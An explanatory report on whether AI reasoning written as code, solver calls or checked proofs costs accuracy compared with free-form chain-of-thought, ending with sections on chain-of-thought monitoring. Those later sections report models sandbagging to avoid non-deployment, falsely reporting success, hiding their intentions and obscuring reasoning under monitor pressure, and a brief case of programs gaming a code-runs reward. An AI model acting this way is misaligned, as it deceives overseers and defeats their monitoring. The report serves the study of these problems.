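THINC's 13-point gain over its own base model combines the effects of further training, access to an interpreter and the new format. ASTER-4B is a better comparison for the format alone, because it has the same base model and similar training but alternates between prose and code. THINC's lead of about 4 points over ASTER-4B suggests that removing most of the prose did not reduce accuracy. But no model in the comparison received the same extra training in prose alone, so the accuracy cost as defined here is still unknown.

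THINC differs from the graph models in almost every respect that could explain their failure on MATH:

- Python has loops and algebra libraries, while the graphs had six operations.
- The THINC model could plan first and revise its approach after each output. The graph models had to write the whole calculation at once.
- THINC-4B used about 13,500 tokens per problem. Qwen3-4B's graphs on MATH averaged 365.
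- THINC started from a model already trained to reason at length.

No experiment has varied these one at a time. Together, though, the two studies suggest that a cramped format lowers accuracy on competition maths more than a requirement to reason in code does. They also weaken the memorisation explanation. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 79% in prose on AIME 2024 and 77% on AIME 2026, which took place after the model's release, so strong prose reasoning doesn't depend on having seen the problems.

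#### What THINC guarantees

Hwang and colleagues report that 99.2% of THINC-4B's answers are grounded in interpreter output, meaning that the final answer appears in the output of at least one code block. An answer can meet this criterion even if the code did not work it out.

A worked example that the researchers gave the 27-billion-parameter model shows the difference. The problem is to find the smallest strip length that guarantees three colours in some strip of a coloured grid. The code tries several lengths, finds a colouring in which no strip of length 11 has three colours, and checks that certain larger blocks would use too many cells of one colour. The model then gives 12 as the answer. The number 12 appears in the outputs only as one of the lengths tried, and no line of code derives it as the answer.

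The model also writes the final answer itself with the question in its context, and it can reason in prose in code comments. THINC is therefore not strictly faithful by construction. A fixed rule that takes the answer from the last code output would bring it closer, perhaps with little loss of accuracy, but the model would need to learn to print its conclusion.

### Rewarding a correct translation

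Rewarding only right answers can lead a model to reason outside the constrained form. *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool* (2025) reports that models trained mainly for correctness reasoned in prose and used Prolog only for the final calculation. Rewarding program structure led to fully symbolic programs, but these were less accurate. The paper calls this a trade-off between accuracy and auditability.

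*SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) rewarded the meaning of the formal text instead of its structure. It used puzzles from SAT-Bench, which start as logical formulas and are turned into stories by a language model. The question is whether all the conditions in a story can hold at once. Because the original formula is available, a solver can check whether the trained model's translation of the story back into logic is equivalent to it. An equivalent translation earned 1 point, and a right answer earned another. Answering "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost slightly more than a point.

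Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained on 1,260 synthetic puzzles with solver programs. The main baseline was ReTool, an earlier training method that rewards correct answers and working code but does not encourage the use of solvers. The second test, Enigmata, contains varied puzzles that were not used in training.

| Model | SAT-Bench | Enigmata |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 14.1% | 33.9% |
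| Qwen3.5-9B, ReTool | 83.5% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SAT-RL | 97.2% | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.0% | 70.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.0% | 72.5% |

On SAT-Bench, the untrained model scored far below the 50% expected from guessing because it rarely used the required answer format. Much of its improvement there is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning.

Training without the equivalence reward lowered accuracy on SAT-Bench from 97.2% to 91.2% and the share of equivalent translations from 94.0% to 80.6%. Roughly a tenth of the answers must then have been right without a correct translation, which can easily happen on yes-or-no questions. Some programs only imported a solver and printed a message, which was enough for a small reward given to code that ran.

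Here, unlike in the Prolog experiments, rewarding a more faithful translation also made the model more accurate. The difference may be that a program with the required structure can still misstate the problem, whereas an equivalent formula cannot. However, Sun and Meel could check equivalence only because they had the original formulas, which most real questions don't come with.

SAT-RL does not guarantee that the solver determines the answer either, because the model reasons in prose between solver calls and writes the answer itself. The training barely affected accuracy on competition maths. On AIME 2025, the model got 208 of 240 attempts right before training and 212 after.

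### Structure without execution

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, ran a more direct comparison with prose. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, each with a supervised stage and then reinforcement learning. One version reasoned in prose, while the other wrote steps that look like Python function calls, each with a name, inputs and an output. No interpreter runs these steps, so the model fills in the outputs itself.

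| Benchmark | Prose | Semi-structured | Accuracy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations from formulas | 75.9% | 83.6% | −7.7 |
| Medical scores from lists of rules | 38.4% | 43.2% | −4.8 |
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 90.9% | −0.4 |
| MATH-500 | 77.0% | 75.2% | +1.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.4% | 34.3% | +4.1 |
| Average of all ten benchmarks | 59.1% | 59.9% | −0.8 |

On average, the structure did not reduce accuracy, and it helped most on medical tasks with a fixed procedure. The training data may have favoured it slightly, because Claude models wrote the semi-structured solutions, while many of the prose solutions came from the original datasets.

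These steps are not faithful by construction, but a short script can audit them. For the rule-based medical scores, one such script checks that the model evaluated every rule it had listed. The model failed this check in 14% of cases. Its answer was right in 21% of the cases that failed and 47% of those that passed. In the formula tasks, the model failed an arithmetic check 49% of the time, but these failures did not predict wrong answers, probably because the scoring allowed small rounding differences and the check did not.

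An audit can show that the model skipped a rule, but not whether it used the steps it recorded. In *Structured Thoughts for Improved Reasoning and Context Pruning*, Sarwar, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when later reasoning has to rely on recorded conclusions. They divided a million prose solutions into sections of scratch work, had another model add a short conclusion to each section, and trained Llama-Nemotron-8B on the result. In a further stage, they hid each section of scratch work from the model once it had written that section's conclusion.

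| Training | Average of seven maths benchmarks | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Scratch work and conclusions, all visible | 73.6% | 63.3% |
| Only conclusions visible to later steps | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Adding conclusions raised accuracy by 2.6 points, but making later steps depend on them lowered it by 6.4 points. The design is less restrictive than factored decomposition because every step still has access to the original question. The loss resembles the earlier loss from answering subquestions in separate contexts.

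Some of this loss may be avoidable. Sarwar and colleagues split the solutions at words such as "Wait", which could cut a step in half and leave its conclusion incomplete. They also used no reinforcement learning after hiding the scratch work, so the model never learned through trial and error which details its conclusions needed to include. THINC's large recovery during reinforcement learning suggests that such training could help, but nobody has tested it on this design.

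### Limits of learning from examples

The least resource-intensive way to train a model for a solver pipeline is to have it imitate correct programs. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate Python solutions to GSM8K questions. They then tested the models on the original questions and on versions with different numbers, for which the same program should work.

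| Model | Original, before | Original, after | Changed numbers, before | Changed numbers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 88.2% | 69.2% | 74.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.2% | 61.0% | 49.6% | 53.7% |

Accuracy rose by 3 to 5 points on both sets, so the gap between them barely narrowed. The models became more consistent, but this included failing every version of a question more often. The training did not reliably improve their reasoning in prose, and it slightly lowered the accuracy of their programs on MATH. Even after training, Llama's programs were less accurate on the original questions than its prose had been before training (91.9%), although the prose was tested with different sampling settings.

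The models often failed to round up, as in the school-bus example, even though their training programs included this step. Automatically rounding the answers raised Llama's accuracy on the changed questions from 74.6% to 83.0%. Some of that gain may reflect mistakes in the answer key. Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the changed questions have wrong reference answers, some of them because of inconsistent rounding.

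In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) trained four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to translate problems into first-order logic for a theorem prover. Accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 26–69% with prompting alone to 93–98% after training. ProofWriter's sentences are simple, and GPT-4o could generate many translations of them for training.

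On FOLIO, where the language is more varied and few reference translations exist, the trained models scored only 30% to 40%. Guessing among the three possible answers would score about 33%, but these pipelines had no fallback, so every failed translation counted as wrong. For Qwen3-4B, 60.1% of the translations ran and 40.4% of all answers were right, so the translations that ran gave the right answer about 67% of the time. Substantial losses came both from formulas that failed to run and from formulas that ran but had the wrong meaning.

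### From small models to frontier models

These experiments show that training can remove much of the accuracy loss for small models, but part of the improvement may not carry over to frontier models. Small models often fail to write valid formulas or follow a format, and training fixes this quickly. Frontier models already do both fairly reliably, so they have less to gain.

How the effect on accuracy varies with model ability also seems to depend on the format. When graphs replaced prose, accuracy on MATH fell by 22 points for Gemma 2 2B, the weakest of the four models, and by 55 points for Qwen3-4B, the strongest. A stronger model has more prose reasoning to lose when the format excludes it. THINC did not show this pattern. It outscored the base model's prose by 10.6 points with 1.7 billion parameters and by 13.1 with 4 billion. Two sizes are too few to extrapolate from, especially since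 the base models were trained differently.

In SAT-RL, a 9-billion-parameter model beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 4 points on the kind of puzzle it had trained on, but trailed Sonnet by nearly 13 points on Enigmata. Training the small model to reason in a constrained form did not make up for the larger model's broader ability.

Nearly all of the training used maths and logic, where a program can check the answers. There is little evidence on other subjects. THINC-4B scored 66.5% on GPQA, almost the same as its base model's 66.3%, while the semi-structured model of Leng and colleagues scored 4 points lower on GPQA than its prose counterpart.

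A convincing test for frontier developers would train two copies of the same large model with equal amounts of reinforcement learning, one reasoning in prose and the other in code. A fixed rule would take the code version's answer from the program's output. The test would need to cover several model sizes and include both maths questions and questions that depend on unstated knowledge. If the accuracy gap closed with more training at every size, today's gap would mostly reflect what developers have chosen to train. If it persisted on the same kinds of question, more training would be unlikely to remove it.

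## What deployed systems show about adoption

No frontier developer appears to have published a test like that. The remaining evidence is what developers sell and use themselves, which is harder to interpret. A company picks a design for its price, speed and convenience as well as its accuracy, and rarely publishes results for the designs it rejected. If most products let the model answer in prose, the reason may be that constrained reasoning is less accurate, but it may also be that it is less convenient or that nobody has trained a large model to do it well.

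### Prose that calls code

Frontier models usually reason in prose and call a tool, such as a Python interpreter, when it seems likely to help. A model asked what £1,000 grows to in ten years at 5% interest might write a line of code, read the output 1628.89 and then write its answer. It could also do the calculation without code, or run the code and ignore the output. This arrangement provides exact execution where that helps, without forcing the model to translate a problem into code when doing so would reduce accuracy.

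Zhang, Colas and colleagues (2025) tested a system of this kind, CodeAdapt, in *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks*. The model has up to ten turns. In each, it can write prose, Python or both, and it sees the output of any code before the next turn. The prompt also contains two solved examples. The system picks these from the model's own attempts at five training problems, favoring solutions that help the model solve the other problems.

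Four ordinary models used CodeAdapt, and each was compared with a related reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1. The reasoning models had no interpreter or examples. The table shows averages over the four pairs. The creativity scores measure how different the words in a set are from one another, and the other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Ordinary model, prose | Code available, no examples | CodeAdapt | Reasoning model |
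|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench (following instructions) | 35.2 | 41.1 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Collie (writing under constraints) | 26.5 | 41.9 | 53.6 | 39.5 |
| MuSR (reading comprehension) | 56.2 | 48.9 | 62.8 | 53.7 |
| Creativity | 76.1 | 73.8 | 83.9 | 75.9 |
| Correcting typos | 52.3 | 46.9 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Countdown (reaching a target number) | 39.7 | 31.3 | 89.5 | 81.6 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 35.0 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 71.8 |
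| Logic grid puzzles | 51.2 | 54.5 | 72.7 | 72.8 |

CodeAdapt beat the reasoning model in three of the four pairs, by up to 22.9% in relative terms, and used 10% to 81% fewer tokens. In the pair with the largest gain, DeepSeek-V3 with CodeAdapt scored 67.2% and R1 scored 54.7%, a difference of 12.5 points. These scores are averages that count every problem equally, and more than half of the 918 problems test instruction following. If each task counts equally, the lead is 8 points.

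R1 was still ahead on all three formal tasks. CodeAdapt's largest lead over R1 was on Collie, where it scored 77.9% to R1's 41.0%. In a typical Collie problem, the model must write a paragraph whose sentences end in particular words. The model drafts the paragraph in prose, and code checks the endings. Much of CodeAdapt's advantage therefore came from checking text rather than computing an answer.

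A better comparison uses the same model for both methods and gives both solved examples. With each task weighted equally, DeepSeek-V3 scored 50.1% in prose and 70.1% with CodeAdapt, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 53.5% and 68.0%. Without solved examples, access to code lowered the average score on four of the eight tasks.

CodeAdapt is not faithful by construction, because the model can reason without code and can give an answer that differs from what its code returns. Gemini did about 80% of its reasoning in code on the logic puzzles, about 20% on AIME and almost none on MuSR. CodeAdapt's gains are evidence that access to an interpreter helps, but they show little about how much accuracy a pipeline would lose if every answer had to come from a program. Even THINC, which moves nearly all the reasoning into code, lets the model write the final answer.

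### Solvers that check answers

Some narrower products give a solver more authority. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's answers with a customer's written rules. The product became generally available in August 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). It reached the Sydney region in June 2026, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) recommended it to regulated industries such as finance, healthcare and legal services.

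Suppose a company grants parental leave after 12 months of employment, and its chatbot tells someone who has worked there for 8 months that they qualify. The company has already turned its leave policy into logical rules. The checker translates the chatbot's statement into the same logic, and a solver finds that the statement conflicts with the policy.

Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. Since a single translation could be wrong, the system makes several and checks whether they are logically equivalent. This should catch random slips, but not a misreading that all the translations share. Bayless and colleagues report soundness above 99%, meaning the system very rarely certifies a statement that doesn't follow from the rules.

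A perfectly sound checker never certifies a wrong answer, but it can still have low coverage, meaning that it certifies few of the correct ones. A sound checker that certified only one correct answer in ten would be of little use. The soundness result doesn't show that the AWS product certifies 99% of correct answers, though a buyer could easily read the advertised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" that way.

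Checking also takes time. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* describes a school technology company that wrote ten logical rules for its learning assistant and cut its response time from 8–13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. This is one customer's result, reported in promotional material, so other customers may wait longer.

In this design the chatbot still answers in free-form prose, and the solver can only pass or flag each answer. The check itself doesn't make the chatbot less accurate, but if the company blocks every answer that the solver can't certify, more questions go unanswered.

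*Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models* (2026) warns that when the logic cannot express the relevant meaning, a solver may make an answer look more rigorous without making it more correct.

### Proofs that follow free reasoning

In mathematics, developers have gone further by having models write proofs that a computer can check. The model's reasoning before the proof can take any form. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction*, an essay on formal verification, that hallucinations along the way don't matter, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

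In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an internal model and used this approach for some of them. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, around 45% of the papers came with Lean code. This share is similar to the execution rate of a solver pipeline. Where there was no Lean proof, OpenAI fell back on a prose proof, which readers had to check themselves.

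Three of the papers contained the same sign error, and OpenAI withdrew them. None of the three had Lean code. This is what one would expect if formal proofs prevent mistakes, but one error is very little evidence about how often the other prose proofs are wrong.

A Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean, which may differ from the one in the paper. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from later in the paper.

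Comparing the two statements can be a lot of work:

- A two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Here the checker would at least reject any attempted proof.
- The company Axiom's formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not met anybody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the exceptional groups. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system could prove it, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

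Running the checker can also take a lot of memory and processing power. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Xena's author ran out of memory trying to check them and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Axiom's own tool comes closer to a faithful pipeline. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that AxiomProver translates a problem into Lean and develops the proof there, and that human mathematicians write the explanation afterwards. The explanation only helps people understand the result, which the formal proof has already established.

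#### Software

Software developers have the same option. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, working with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years, so few projects had them. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

The proofs for the 123 verified libraries run to 180 million lines, according to Smith (2026) in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or about 1.5 million lines per library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply only to 239 specific entry points, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system. Within those limits, the program will not crash or misuse memory, though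 it could still compute the wrong result.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the difficulty lies in writing the specification and choosing the assumptions. Solver pipelines have the same weakness when they translate problems into formal language.

#### What a certificate leaves out

A checked proof confirms the result but not the reasoning that led to it. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published only 10 summaries of its model's reasoning alongside 722 papers. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

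Even a finished proof sometimes explains little. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean, and that six checkers have accepted it but no human has read it. Faithfulness by construction promises only that the theorem follows from the written steps. This proof meets that standard, but people still can't say why the theorem is true.

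A certificate also can't reveal what a model chose not to do, because the checker has nothing to examine if the model deliberately fails to find a proof. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, describes a test in which OpenAI models learned from the prompt that they would not be deployed if they showed certain advanced knowledge. One model decided in its chain-of-thought to pick a wrong option on purpose.

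### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety use the term "alignment tax" for the lower accuracy, higher running costs or slower development that can result from making a system safer. The usual argument is that competition makes a large tax hard to sustain, because a developer that accepts it may lose customers to one that doesn't. This could change if regulation imposed the tax on every developer, or if customers valued the guarantee enough.

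Faithful-by-construction reasoning has been more accurate than free-form chain-of-thought on large logic puzzles but much less accurate on school science. A developer can get most of the gain without the loss by making the solver optional, so competition should favour optional tools even if faithful pipelines are sometimes more accurate. Formatting is probably a minor obstacle by comparison, since several newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when asked for formats such as JSON.

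Many requests, such as one for a tactful reply to a complaint, can't be usefully stated in formal terms, and sellers of solver products accept this limit. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) states that automated reasoning needs precise, formal rules and is unsuitable for subjective decisions that require human judgment. A general-purpose assistant needs another way to handle such requests.

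Either faithful-by-construction reasoning or free-form chain-of-thought could be more efficient to run. CodeAdapt's savings show that code can replace a lot of prose, but repeated translations add delay, and proofs with millions of lines take a lot of time and compute to write and check.

### When a small loss is worth accepting

The case for paying the tax is strongest where a mistake costs much more than a refusal to answer. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* and passing a question to a person costs *D*. Free-form reasoning gets a share *w* of all questions wrong. The pipeline gets a smaller share *v* wrong and declines a share *d*. The pipeline is cheaper overall if

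*L* × (*w* − *v*) > *D* × *d*

An insurer's free-form model might be right on 95% of claims and wrong on 5%, while a pipeline is right on 89%, wrong on 1% and declines 10%, which go to human review. The pipeline's accuracy cost is 6 points, but it is still cheaper if a mistake costs more than 2.5 times as much as a review. If a review costs £20 and a mistake costs £1,000, then for every thousand claims the insurer would lose £50,000 to mistakes with free-form reasoning and spend £12,000 on mistakes and reviews with the pipeline.

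The insurer may not need the pipeline for this benefit, though. It could let the model answer in prose, have a solver check each answer against the policy, and send any failed answers to a person. If the checker is about as good as the pipeline's translation, this could be just as safe, and reviewers would still have the free-form answers to consider.

Checking a model's decision against rules afterwards is a poorer substitute for faithful-by-construction reasoning when somebody needs the reason for the decision. If two applicants are eligible for one place, choosing either follows the rules, so the checker can't detect that the model preferred one because of their name. A pipeline that ranks the applicants with an explicit formula would show what decided between them, unless the name had already influenced the facts or weights in the formula.

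### The case for monitoring prose

Developers can also get some of the benefits of faithful reasoning by letting the model think freely and having a second model read its chain-of-thought. Guan and colleagues argue that for this to work, the chain-of-thought must be monitorable but need not be faithful. It is monitorable if a monitor can use it to predict something specific about the model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating on a test.

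A monitor's score is the product of two rates: how often it detects the behaviour when the behaviour occurs, and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and a perfect one scores 1. Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read only the chain-of-thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's tool calls and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor.

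OpenAI already uses such monitors on its training runs and its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It has also added monitorability results to the published safety reports of several models and released many of its tests for other developers to use.

Monitoring suits developers because it works on any task and doesn't change how the model reasons. It would still be useful if they adopted solver pipelines, because the prose a reasoning model writes before its program may show why it wrote that program.

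However, monitoring guarantees nothing. When a broken tool made a task impossible, some models falsely reported success, and their reasoning showed no sign of the lie. Guan and colleagues suggest that this lie is so easy that a model can tell it without written reasoning. When they deliberately rewarded a model for obscuring its reasoning, the text became much shorter and sometimes consisted of a single filler word such as "Weasel". Their tests detected the change, but a model could learn subtler ways to obscure its reasoning.

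### The monitorability tax

Monitoring has its own price, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The company has used the term for two different sacrifices.

The earlier tax is the improvement a developer gives up by not training strongly on the chain-of-thought. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that rewarding a model for reasoning that looked acceptable to a monitor could at first make it more capable and better behaved. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating and learned to hide its intentions.

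The later one concerns the choice of model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that a developer can often replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model is much easier to monitor and almost as capable, but uses more computing power. OpenAI applies the term to both the extra computing power and the small loss of capability. OpenAI tested this on maths, science and coding, and trained each model only once, so the trade-off may differ elsewhere.

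OpenAI already seems to accept the first tax. Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI and others avoid directly rewarding or penalising the style or content of the chain-of-thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it may need to accept the second tax as models improve and the stakes rise.

No developer appears to have published how much accuracy it gave up in a product for either faithful reasoning or monitorable prose. The 3- or 4-point losses in many experiments therefore can't be compared with a known limit on what developers will tolerate. Developers have visibly accepted other burdens, such as a second or two of delay for a solver check or the computing power needed to write and verify a long proof.
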